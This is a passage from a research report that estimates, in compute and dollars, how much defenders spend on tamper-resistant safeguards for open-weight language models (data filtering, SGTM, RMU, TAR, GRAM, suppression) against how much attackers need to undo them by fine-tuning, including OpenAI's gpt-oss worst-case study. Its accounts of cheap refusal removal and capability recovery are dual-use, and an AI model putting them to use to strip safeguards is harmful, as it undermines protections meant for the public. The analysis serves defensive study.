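The main test used a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the forget set. Shilov and colleagues set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer for biology. They compared SGTM with RMU and with two data filters, a weak one that removed biology articles and a strict one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

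Masking adds almost no FLOP to a training run, but the resulting model is slightly worse than one trained normally. Shilov and colleagues measure this drop in quality by how much less compute a normal run would need to reach the same loss. This compute penalty serves as D here because it is roughly the extra compute the developer would need to make up the difference.

The attacker fine-tuned all the weights on half biology and half other text until the loss on biology matched the unprotected model's, so these are breaking points. The last two columns are calculated from a T of 7.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and about 520,000 tokens per attack step.

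| Method | Penalty, general knowledge | Penalty, subjects close to biology | Steps to recover | A (FLOP) | A/T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | not reported | not reported | 50 | 4.0 × 10¹⁶ | 0.5% |
| Weak filter | −10% | 7% | 325 | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ | 3.4% |
| Strict filter | −15% | 67% | 350 | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ | 3.6% |
| SGTM | 5% | 38% | 350 | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ | 3.6% |

The filters have negative penalties on general knowledge because training ran for a fixed number of steps, so other articles replaced the removed ones. SGTM's 5% appears as 6% elsewhere in the same paper.

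SGTM's D/A is about 1.4 on general knowledge, or 1.7 with the higher figure, and about 10.5 on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. A developer who sells a medical assistant would have to consider the 10.5 ratio, while one who mostly cares about history or programming might not.

RMU's ratio is even lower. RMU ran for 250 steps with batches of 4, which took roughly 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP if the sequences had 1,024 tokens and each step also processed a retain-set batch. That makes D/A about 0.08, yet RMU was by far the easiest of the four to undo. The attacker's large batches probably inflate A, since each attack step processed 128 times as many sequences as one RMU batch.

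The increase from RMU to SGTM is more informative. The defender gives up about 3.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP more with SGTM, and the attacker needs 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP more. The defender therefore gives up about 1.6 FLOP for each FLOP added to the attack, a ratio calculated here from the general-knowledge penalty. For the move from LLMU to TAR, the ratio was about 60.

That figure is probably higher than it would be for a real dangerous subject. A/T depends on how common the subject is in the training data, and biology made up 3.7% of the tokens, which Shilov and colleagues say is probably more than a real dangerous subject would. That share works out to about 190 million biology tokens for an unprotected model, and the attacker needed 92 million to catch up with it. For a subject that makes up a thousandth of the data, A/T could be far smaller. The models were also too small to give meaningful WMDP scores,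 so recovery here means predicting biology text well, which may take more or less training than answering questions about it.

SGTM might look resistant only because a worse model learns everything more slowly. To check, Shilov and colleagues attacked filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when the models' general knowledge was no better than SGTM's. SGTM resisted the attack for about as long as the weakly filtered model. But its biology loss fell faster in the first steps, so some of the knowledge may have been only shallowly removed.

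### Where the returns stop

With both methods, resistance approaches that of a model trained on filtered data and then levels off. The two filters in the table suggest that this happens because, once little of the subject is left in the weights, the attacker has to teach it almost from the beginning, so removing more adds little work. The strict filter's penalty on neighbouring subjects was 60 percentage points larger than the weak filter's, but it added only 25 steps to the attack, or about 230 FLOP of penalty for each extra FLOP the attacker needed (arithmetic).

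Spending on removal can therefore raise A only to the cost of teaching the subject to a model that never learned it. To raise A further, the developer has to make the model harder to teach, as Glarou and Jaggi seem to have done with their suppression steps during pretraining.

No published results for UNDO or SGTM show how the attacker's breaking point changes with the defender's compute. UNDO's curves plot performance rather than breaking points as the defender's compute varies, and SGTM has breaking points for only one level of defence.

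### When the labels are incomplete

SGTM's advantage over filtering is clearest when a classifier misses documents. Once the set-aside parameters have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject tends to update them too, which Cloud and colleagues call absorption.

Shilov and colleagues measured leakage in a 64-million-parameter model trained so that its Spanish ability could be removed. They left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the removable parameters, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the network. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all 144 million tokens. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

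The missing labels were a random sample, which makes the test easier than real classification. A classifier that fails on documents in an unfamiliar style would leave all of them unlabelled, and the set-aside parameters might never absorb their content. The attack on the Wikipedia models is somewhat more realistic, because articles labelled as something else also contained biology.

### Several versions from one run

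A developer that deletes parameters before release can keep the complete model for its own servers. SGTM's standard settings are poor for this, because the complete model learned biology so slowly that its penalty on the subject was 85%. Looser masking cut that penalty to 30%, and deleting the parameters still raised it to 88%, compared with 95% for the weak filter.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) designed a successor for this purpose called GRAM. It adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer, and the developer can remove any combination of subjects. In a test on children's stories, the model with modules removed did as well on general text as a normal model after 94% of its training, compared with 96% for filtered models. GRAM produced five versions from one training run, while filtering needed five runs. Its D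 is therefore easier to justify if the developer wants several versions, but filtering is simpler for a single open-weight release. Roland and colleagues report that Anthropic has not applied the method to its production models.

They also trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, far larger than those in the SGTM study. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. Under attack, larger models recovered less of the removed subject relative to an unprotected model of the same size, but in absolute terms they were still better at that subject than smaller ones.

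The attack used about 0.5 million tokens at every model size, while the training text grew with the model. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the attack works out to 0.05% of T for the smallest model and 0.0005% for the largest. It therefore shrank a hundredfold relative to training, which could account for some or all of the apparent gain. To find out whether A/T rises with size, someone would have to keep training each model until it recovered.

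## Filtering at the level of tokens, across model sizes

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, ran a test of this kind on models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They trained each model on filtered data, then fine-tuned it until it caught up with an unfiltered model of the same size. Their filter is finer than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, since it can remove single tokens from a document and keep the rest.

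### Masking and removing tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page. In FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational web pages that Rathi and Radford used, only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. A document classifier flagged 18% of the pages as medical, but about half of the tokens on those pages were not medical. Such a filter discards a lot of harmless text and still lets through medical sentences on other pages. Models can learn from such fragments. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents.

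The study tested two ways of filtering tokens. With loss masking, the medical tokens stay in the model's context, but the model isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the original token never appears in the context.

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to show any dangerous ability. Biology was the subject closest to medicine that they wanted to preserve. In models with 521 million parameters, they varied the share of filtered tokens from 3% to 50%. For the same damage to medical prediction, filtering tokens damaged biology less than filtering whole documents.

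At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and the only visible decline elsewhere was a slight one in biology. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with loss masking gave bullying and social media as causes. Models trained with token removal could still learn to refuse medical questions, and after the same refusal training they refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model learned this poorly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

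### A 7,000-fold slowdown

Rathi and Radford express the lost ability as compute, much like the compute penalty for SGTM. From a line through their unfiltered models' results, they read off how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach a filtered model's medical loss:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{unfiltered}}} \quad \text{at equal medical loss}$$

For the largest model, the slowdown was more than 7,000 with token removal and around 30 with document filtering. Both rose with model size.

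The 7,000-fold figure for token filtering is less certain than the smaller figure for document filtering. At about 20 training tokens per parameter, the 1.8-billion-parameter model takes 4.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Dividing by 7,000 gives 5.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, enough to train an unfiltered model of about 22 million parameters at the same token ratio. The smallest unfiltered model in the series had 61 million parameters and took eight times that much compute, so the 7,000 figure seems to rely on extrapolating well below the measured range. The equivalent model for document filtering has about 330 million parameters, well inside that range.

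Both slowdown figures describe how little medicine the model knows at release, measured in ordinary pretraining on mixed web text. They don't measure how much more work an attacker must do, because an attacker uses concentrated medical text and starts from a model that already knows English and biology. For example, the model unlearned with RMU started with a medical loss about three times that of the token-removal model, yet it needed the least fine-tuning to recover.

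### Recovery after release

Rathi and Radford attacked each model by fine-tuning it on PubMed medical articles, using the learning rate that brought it level with the unfiltered model fastest. At 1.8 billion parameters, recovery took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, 3 times as many after loss masking and 13 times as many after token removal. RMU's disadvantage grew with model size. Larger filtered models were further behind in medicine at release, but the fine-tuning needed for recovery fell with size as a share of pretraining compute for every method, including token removal.

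Glarou and Jaggi used the same corpus and subject for their work on suppression. They trained models at 20 tokens per parameter and reported how many tokens each attack needed. Token counts in the table are in millions, and the last two columns show the attack tokens divided by the pretraining tokens.

| Method | 113M | 224M | 521M | 1.03B | A/T, smallest | A/T, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
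| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.006% | 0.0005% |
| Token removal | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.007% | 0.001% |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.008% | 0.0007% |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 | 0.017% | 0.010% |

These attacks take very little compute. On a chip that sustains 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, undoing document filtering in the largest model takes about 6 seconds, and undoing suppression takes about 2 minutes (arithmetic). Each attack step used 40,960 tokens, so every entry in the first three rows is two to six steps, and the small trends in those rows could easily be noise. The increase for suppression, from about 10 steps to 51, is too large to be noise. But Glarou and Jaggi used weaker suppression for the largest model and removed 20% of tokens instead of 15%, so the 1.03B column is not strictly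 comparable with the others.

The test's standard for recovery is also low. An attack succeeds when the model predicts PubMed text as well as the unfiltered model does, which it can partly achieve by learning how medical papers are written. At 521 million parameters, the document-filtered model's loss on the answers to medical questions was 1.37 above the unfiltered model's before the attack. Once the attack had brought its PubMed loss down to the unfiltered model's, the gap on the answers was 1.54, so the attack had not restored any of that ability. An attacker who wants correct medical answers would need more compute than the table suggests, and nobody has measured how that amount changes with model size.

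This probably explains much of the contrast with the 305 million tokens of fine-tuning in O'Brien and colleagues' tests, which scored models on exam questions. When Glarou and Jaggi ran longer attacks on their two largest models, the suppressed model stayed worse at medical questions than the document-filtered one, but by the end it was no worse than the model with token removal.

The two papers differ on how much token removal adds to document filtering. It made the attacker need almost nine times as many tokens in Rathi and Radford's largest models, but only about twice as many in Glarou and Jaggi's. One likely reason is that Glarou and Jaggi set their document filter to catch 99% of medical documents, which meant discarding many harmless ones too. With a more balanced setting, their classifier would have missed 15% of medical documents. Neither pair rescaled the weights before attacking,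 a step that sped up recovery in Rosati and colleagues' experiment on a filtered model.

### A power law for recovery cost

A power law is a simple way to describe how recovery cost depends on size:

$$C = C_0 \left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{k}$$

C is the recovery compute, A, for a model with N parameters, and C₀ is the known recovery compute for a model with N₀ parameters. The exponent k determines how fast recovery compute grows with model size. Compute per token is proportional to the number of parameters, so k is 1 if the attacker needs the same number of tokens at every size. It is below 1 if larger models need fewer tokens and above 1 if they need more.

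Training compute also grows with model size, at a rate that depends on how much text the developer uses. If every model trains on the same text, T is proportional to N. If the developer uses 20 tokens per parameter, as both pairs of researchers did, T is proportional to N². The table shows the calculated effect of making a model ten times larger.

| k | Attacker's tokens | Recovery cost | A/T, same training text | A/T, 20 tokens per parameter |
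|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 0.32 | × 3.2 | × 0.32 | × 0.032 |
| 1 | × 1 | × 10 | × 1 | × 0.1 |
| 2 | × 10 | × 100 | × 10 | × 1 |

The recovery share therefore stays constant at k = 1 if the amount of training text is fixed, and at k = 2 if it grows in proportion to the number of parameters. In the second case, the compute an attacker needs to recover the capability from a downloaded model can rise tenfold while falling as a share of the compute needed to train from scratch.

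Both papers include attacks that ran until the models recovered, so k can be estimated from their results. Glarou and Jaggi's smallest and largest models give a k of about 0.9 for document filtering, 1.2 for token removal, 0.9 for RMU after filtering, and 1.8 for suppression (calculated here at 6 FLOP per parameter per token). All four are below 2, and Rathi and Radford's falling shares also imply a k below 2 for models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. These estimates come from one harmless subject, a lenient test of recovery, and a small range of model sizes, so using them to predict the compute needed to attack a 70-billion-parameter model would be a guess.

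Large models may have a lower k because they tend to learn more from each example and may be able to work out missing facts from related ones they already know. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering might stop becoming more effective as models grow, and then become less effective, because a sufficiently capable model could learn the subject from a few documents the filter missed or a few examples in the prompt. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

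The main reason to expect a higher k is that a larger unfiltered model has learned more medicine, so a filtered model of the same size has more to catch up on. This matters to an attacker who wants everything the unfiltered model could do, but one who needs a fixed level of help gains nothing from matching a larger model. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, medical loss still fell as the filtered models grew, though more slowly than in unfiltered ones. A larger filtered model therefore starts closer to any fixed level, and k for an attacker who needs only that level could be well below the figures above.

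### The cost of labelling tokens

Filtering tokens requires a label for every token, which is harder to get than a label for every document. Rathi and Radford started by applying a sparse autoencoder to Gemma 2 9B. This tool breaks a model's internal activations into thousands of features that each tend to respond to a particular theme. The researchers selected 600 features with medical descriptions and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one.

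Running this on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they trained a simpler classifier on a sample of 8.2 million tokens. It combines two language models of 224 million parameters each, one reading the text forwards and the other backwards, because a word like "virus" can be medical or not depending on what comes before and after it. The classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on about 11% of tokens. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse, so a developer may be able to skip the autoencoder.

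The compute figures below are calculated from these details. Running both models takes about 9 × 10⁸ FLOP per token. For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, labelling all the training text takes 3.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 8% of T. Training the two classifier models took roughly another 12%, but a developer only has to do that once. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained at 20 tokens per parameter, labelling with the same classifier would take about 0.2% of T.

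Filtering for only part of the training run saves little and is much less effective. When Rathi and Radford delayed loss masking until 40% of the way through, the slowdown shrank by about a factor of ten. A developer is therefore unlikely to get most of the benefit by filtering only a short final phase, which O'Brien and colleagues did not test.

### Does the ratio improve with size?

As with document filtering, D depends on the amount of text, so at 20 tokens per parameter it is proportional to N, and D/A stays constant when k is 1. With the labelling figure above and Glarou and Jaggi's token counts, D/A is about 19,000 at 113 million parameters and 13,000 at 1.03 billion, excluding classifier training (arithmetic). This fall favours the defender, but it comes from fewer than two attack steps and a changed filter setting. Both values are far above the 15 to 21 calculated for *Deep Ignorance*,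 largely because A here covers only matching the unfiltered model on PubMed text.

Recovery compute rose most steeply for suppression, but D/A did not improve. Glarou and Jaggi take one suppression step after every 50 pretraining steps, which adds about 2% to pretraining compute at any model size. Dividing that 2% by the recovery shares gives a D/A of about 116, 191, 132 and 197 from the smallest model to the largest, excluding the filter's compute. The attacker's compute grew almost 50-fold over this range, while the defender's grew more than 80-fold because T did.

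A 2% overhead is still much lower than the 10% and 20% in the earlier examples. If suppression multiplied A by 20 for the 6.9-billion-parameter filtered model, D would rise from 0.83% of T to 2.83%, and D/A would fall to about a sixth of its previous value.

Using more compute for suppression did not make the smallest model more resistant. Glarou and Jaggi tried a suppression step after every 20 pretraining steps instead of every 50, which raised the compute overhead from 2% to 5%, and weakened each step to keep general performance about the same. The attacker then needed 2.77 times as many tokens as with filtering alone, compared with 3.05 times at the lower overhead. Making each step stronger requires no extra compute and helped up to a point, beyond which general performance fell and the attack took hardly any longer.

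## Costs that the compute ratio leaves out

The ratios so far compare one successful defence with one successful attack, but they leave out other costs to both sides. Additional defender costs raise D/A, and additional attacker costs lower it. Some of these costs are extra compute, while others are labour, data or lost quality, which are hard to express in FLOP.

### The defender's other bills

Testing is the easiest of these costs to count. To test TAR's biosecurity safeguard, Tamirisa and colleagues ran 26 attacks of 500 steps, each with three random seeds. By simple arithmetic, that is 39,000 attack steps, compared with 48,000 simulated steps in the training run, so testing the safeguard took almost as much work as building it. The chemistry and cybersecurity safeguards each faced 24 attacks, which adds 36,000 steps per subject. The European Commission's convention excludes evaluations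 from training compute, but developers need them to know how well a safeguard works.

A broader test takes more compute. Hossain and colleagues used nine kinds of attack with up to 40 trials each, or up to 360 runs per model. If every run were as long as the longest in their search, testing one 8-billion-parameter model would take 5.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about $3,200 at the earlier prices. That is more than ten times the cost of the TAR training run. The developer has to try all the attacks to find out which ones work, while an attacker can stop at the first success.

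Failed designs and the search for good settings also add to D. The TAR paper describes at least seven other versions of the biosecurity safeguard, including the variants above, one without the initial safeguard, and the first public release, which the team had to replace. Some of these were experiments to explain the method, and a developer who adopts the published settings can skip them.

TAR also needs a separate training run for each subject. An attacker who only wants help with biology doesn't have to undo the chemistry safeguard.

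The table shows how the ratio for the reliable 1,000-step attack on TAR changes when each item alone is added to the original training run. All figures are calculated using the same batch sizes and sequence lengths as before, and assume that every version trained for 750 outer updates.

| Item added to D | Extra compute (FLOP) | D/A |
|---|---|---|
| None (the training run alone) | 0 | 61 |
| Testing the biosecurity safeguard | 3.1 × 10¹⁹ | 100 |
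| Chemistry and cybersecurity safeguards | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 180 |
| Seven other biosecurity versions | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 360 |
| Lost ability, if worth 1% of T | 7.2 × 10²¹ | 9,200 |

Adding the three middle items to the original run brings D to 4.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP and D/A to about 520. That much compute would still cost only about $2,300 in GPU time.

Lost ability could outweigh all of this. The 1% in the last row is an invented figure that treats the loss as a compute penalty, as the SGTM study does. TAR lowered general accuracy by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three subjects, and a developer would probably need far more than 1% of T to make up for that. If the losses from the three safeguards added up, a model with all three would lose about 32 of its roughly 43 points above chance on MMLU. Tamirisa and colleagues don't report results for such a model, so the true loss could be smaller.

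A failed safeguard takes much more compute to fix when it is part of pretraining. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that a filter did not work, and may then have to retrain from scratch. For the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance*, one such failure would raise D about 120-fold, from 0.83% of T to slightly more than T. Casper and colleagues add that when developers publish descriptions of their models, they often leave out how much data they filtered and how much compute the filtering took, so outsiders can't calculate D for those models.

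Some of these costs recur with every new version. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.AI, 2026) is joint guidance for open-weight releases from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the Chinese model developer Z.AI. It advises developers to retest the affected parts of a model after any material change to its training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. An attacker who wants the new version has to tamper with it too, so frequent releases raise costs for both sides, but an attacker who is content with the old version has no further costs.

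### The attacker's other bills

Failed attempts raise A and lower the ratio, as with the repeated seeds for TAR. The added expense is small, since even a 40-trial search costs only a few hundred dollars. Later attackers may avoid it, because anyone who finds working settings can publish them.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found that some fine-tuning defences fail against attacks that need no training, so A can be near zero.

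How much data an attacker needs depends on what they want to restore. Removing refusals takes very little. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) presents software that measures how much more dangerous a model becomes once its safeguards are gone. The paper's harmful training set had only 51 examples. The original Llama and Qwen models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the tampered models complied with up to 95%.

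Restoring knowledge requires documents on the subject, and good ones can be hard to find. O'Brien and colleagues had a ready-made collection of papers for their attack on filtered models. Tamirisa and colleagues wanted to attack each of their safeguards with text unlike anything used in training. They had such a set for biology but could not obtain one of equal quality for chemistry or cybersecurity, so they tested those safeguards with two fewer attacks. An attacker with a real target would have to find, check and sort the material without a benchmark to guide the choice. A does not include this work, so the ratios for filtered models probably overstate the defender's disadvantage.

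Fine-tuning a large model also requires enough GPU memory, which a FLOP count doesn't measure. At two bytes per parameter, a 300-billion-parameter model takes up 600 gigabytes, nearly all the memory of a machine with eight H100 chips. That is about the largest model that Dombrowski and colleagues' software can fine-tune on such a machine. Llama-3.1-405B did not fit, so they had to write separate code to train a compressed version. Renting eight chips costs only about $16 an hour at the earlier price of $2 per GPU-hour, so working around the memory limit takes more skill than money.

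Tampering can damage the attacker's copy of the model. Dombrowski and colleagues asked the tampered models 100 harmless trivia questions and had another language model rate the answers. After fine-tuning, the ratings were typically 10 to 30 percentage points lower than for the original models, though scores on WMDP's multiple-choice questions barely changed. The damage was smaller in larger models, and another way of removing the safeguards caused almost none. An attacker who needs good written answers may therefore need more than A, because of repairs or further attempts, but this extra effort seems to be smaller for the larger models, which matter most.

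### A well-resourced attacker: gpt-oss

The attacks above were all small. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried a much larger one on a near-final version of the 120-billion-parameter model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an adversary with machine-learning expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers), the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time. They also assumed the adversary could not train a comparable model from scratch.

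At $2 per GPU-hour, $1 million buys 500,000 GPU-hours, or 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP at the sustained speed used earlier. That works out to about 230,000 times the compute of the reliable attack on TAR and a quarter of T for Llama-3-8B. This figure can't serve as A because the researchers assumed the $1 million budget rather than measuring what they used.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. With mild tuning, refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. They then trained it further on biology, using a mix of public, internal and synthetic data, and taught it to use a web browser better. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking-competition challenges.

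OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a model available only through the company's own services. It had judged o3 below its "High" risk level, at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. It also fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with browsing. In cybersecurity, the extra training made no clear difference, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

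The attacker's cost therefore depends heavily on the goal. Making gpt-oss comply was easy, but making it better at biology took expert data and OpenAI's own training software. Even then, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The model had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, and the researchers attribute its weak cybersecurity results to a lack of general skills, such as time management and reliable tool use, so these results are not evidence that a safeguard withstood a million-dollar attack.

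OpenAI's researchers had advantages that are hard to buy, including internal datasets and the training methods used for the company's reasoning models. They say some of the datasets took more expertise to build than a novice would have. But they also describe their data as small and incomplete and their tools as basic, so a determined outsider might do better in some areas. The results also apply only to a model from 2025, and the same budget spent on a more capable model could produce something much more dangerous.

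### What the filtered data contributed

OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biology, and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. To look for an effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. After both models received the same training to remove refusals, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict, so halving the data had no substantial effect.

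The researchers suggest that attackers may therefore gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text. But they also list among the study's limitations that putting the filtered documents back might improve the model further, which they did not test.

This is weak evidence against filtering in general. A model may learn most of what a large biology collection contains from half of it, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document. The comparison is also weak evidence about OpenAI's filter for hazardous content, because the company first used that filter for GPT-4o and may have used it for o4-mini as well. Casper and colleagues conclude from the mixed results that filtering can work, but that its success may depend on how developers do it. For gpt-oss, halving the biology data added almost nothing to D and no measurable amount to A.

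### Paying for expertise

Labour can easily cost more than compute on both sides. Suppose a developer needs two person-years to design and test a safeguard like TAR, an attacker needs one week to break it, and both pay $100 an hour. Labour costs the developer $400,000 and the attacker $4,000. GPU time adds about $270 for the training run and $4 for the attack, roughly a thousandth of each total. The developer spends about 100 times as much as the attacker, but that ratio depends almost entirely on the working hours, which are invented for this example.

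Published work lowers labour costs for both the developer and the attacker. If a second developer could reuse the code and finish in two months, the developer's labour cost would fall to about $33,000 and the ratio to 8. If the attacker could also follow a published method and finish in a day, the ratio would rise to about 40.

AI agents that write code and run experiments could have a similar effect, but none of these studies measures how much expertise such agents replace. Agents would help both developers and attackers, but attackers may gain more because adjusting and repeating a short training run is easier to delegate than designing a new defence.

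### One tampered copy can serve everyone

A developer pays for a safeguard once, however many people download the model. Removing it can also be a one-time cost, because the first successful attacker can share the result. Concordia AI and Z.AI point out that people with few resources don't have to tamper with a model themselves, because they can use a version that a more capable team has altered and released.

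Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and removing it costs $10,000, so the ratio in dollars is 100. The table shows the cost per user as the number of users grows. The last row uses gpt-oss's 3 million monthly downloads as a rough user count, although one person may download a model many times.

| Users on each side | Safeguard, per user | Tampering, if each attacker works alone | Tampering, if they share one copy |
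|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $10 |
| 3 million | $0.33 | $10,000 | $0.003 |

Sharing lowers the cost per user at the same rate on both sides, but it removes an advantage the defender would otherwise have. If 1,000 attackers worked separately, they would spend $10 million in total, ten times as much as the defender. If they shared one copy, they would spend $10,000 in total, a hundredth of what the defender spends. Doubling the cost of tampering would add $10 million to the attackers' total in the first case and $10,000, or $10 per person, in the second.

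A safeguard therefore has to deter the person most willing to pay for an attack and give away the result, not just the typical attacker. Thousands of modified models are already online, so it seems that many people are willing to share them, at least while tampering is inexpensive. But someone who spends $1 million on a weapons project has more reason to keep the model private.

Everyone who uses a very large model needs enough hardware to run it, or access to someone else's, and sharing the model file doesn't reduce that expense. People who download a tampered model also have to trust whoever altered it. Casper and colleagues note that a single contributor can hide harmful behaviour in a model that others pass on. Hosting sites can remove tampered versions, which makes them harder to find but doesn't delete the copies people already have.

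## What a favourable ratio would look like

A developer who wants to deter even the attacker most willing to pay needs some standard for how much attacker cost is enough. The quantities used so far suggest four:

- D/A is below 1, so the attacker needs more compute than the defender added.
- A is close to T, so downloading the model saves the attacker almost nothing.
- A is above the budget of the attackers the developer is worried about.
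- A rises at least in proportion to D, so doubling the spending on defence at least doubles the cost of an attack.

In each case, A has to be the cost of the least expensive attack that works, not the largest attack that a safeguard survived.

### Spending less than the attacker

D/A doesn't measure the size of either cost, so protection can be worthless when the ratio is low and useful when it is high. Both cases in this table are invented.

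| Case | D | A | D/A | Effect on an attacker with $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both costs are tiny | $5 | $10 | 0.5 | None |
| Rich developer, poor attacker | $5 million | $50,000 | 100 | Can't afford the attack |

RMU came close to the first case in Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiments. Its D/A was about 0.08, but undoing it took less than 7 minutes on one chip, which works out to about 22 cents at the earlier price of $2 per GPU-hour.

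D can even be zero. Rosati and colleagues studied a developer who keeps the dangerous data and only changes its position in training. In their toy model, a single parameter starts at 0, and each training step moves it a fixed fraction η of the way towards the current example's label. One example has the label the developer wants to hide, either +1 or −1, and all the others have the label 0. Each harmless example after the hidden one moves the parameter back towards 0. If the hidden example comes early, the released model outputs almost 0, although the sign of that output still reveals the hidden label.

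Reordering the data adds no compute, so D/A is 0, the lowest possible value. But each step of fine-tuning at the same rate closes a fraction η of the attacker's remaining gap, and training had closed only one such fraction even when the hidden example came last. Moving the example to the beginning therefore adds at most one step to the attack, as calculated from Rosati and colleagues' formulas. In their tests on Pythia-160M, a small language model, recovery tended to take longer when the target data came earlier.

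D/A is still useful for choosing between two defences that raise A to the same level. But a developer deciding whether to add a safeguard at all should compare D with its budget and with the harm the safeguard would prevent.

For the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues, D/A would reach 1 if recovery took as much compute as the most expensive filter, which used 0.83% of the training run's compute. The attack would then need 4.6 billion tokens at their measured 8.32 FLOP per parameter per token, or 6.4 billion at the standard 6. Their actual attack used 305 million. The H100 chips in their pretraining runs sustained about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At that rate, an attack that brought D/A to 1 would take around 130 GPU-hours and cost about $260 (arithmetic), which would hardly inconvenience an attacker.

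### Whether that much text exists

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models by training them on 24,453 papers, or about 152 million tokens. To reach 4.6 to 6.4 billion tokens, an attacker would have to train on these papers 30 to 42 times, or find 740,000 to 1 million papers of similar length. The papers, which come from WMDP, cover a narrow subject, and there may not be that many more on it.

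The open web has more text, though of lower quality. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model with a much narrower filter, which removed a document only if the classifier gave it a probability above 50%. This filter removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents and 2.02% of the annealing documents. If these were of average length, they would total about 5.7 billion tokens, which is within the range above. The true amount could be larger, because scientific papers are longer than most web pages, or smaller, because the classifier makes mistakes.

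An attacker could therefore probably find enough text, but the model would learn less per token from most of it than from the papers. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to become a bottleneck before compute does. They suggest that collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take significant expert input, while a few thousand extra training steps would add very little to the cost. They also say that the link between the effort put into such a dataset and the damage it can do is poorly understood.

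### Training cost as a ceiling

Tamirisa and colleagues left out attackers who could afford to train their own model, and the existence of that option puts a ceiling on what any safeguard can achieve. An attacker will choose the least expensive way to reach the level of performance p that they need:

$$\text{attacker's cost} = \min\big(A,\; C_{\text{scratch}}(p),\; C_{\text{other}}\big)$$

C_scratch(p) is the cost of training a model from random parameters until it reaches p, and C_other is the cost of getting the same help from a different model. Once A exceeds either cost, raising it further has no effect.

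C_other can be far below T. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models that were already available: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, at least one of them scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. The researchers had not fine-tuned these models or given them the same tools, so the tests probably understated what they could do. Even if gpt-oss had had a perfect safeguard, attackers could still have removed the safeguards from one of the other models.

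Attackers can also train a replacement on the released model's outputs. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), a study of image generators, excludes this attack because no defence in the weights can withstand it, even in principle. The attack is less of a threat to filtering, because a model that never learned a subject has little on that subject to copy.

The ceiling is lower still for an attacker who wants only one subject, because removing a subject can raise A only to the cost of teaching it to the model. Training on everything the filter removed should be roughly enough for that. If the removed text made up a share s of the training tokens, then roughly

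$$A \lesssim s \times T$$

With 5.7 billion relevant tokens out of 550 billion, s is about 1%. The filter took almost as much compute as training on those tokens, so however well it worked, its D/A could not fall below about 0.8 to 1.1, depending on the FLOP per token.

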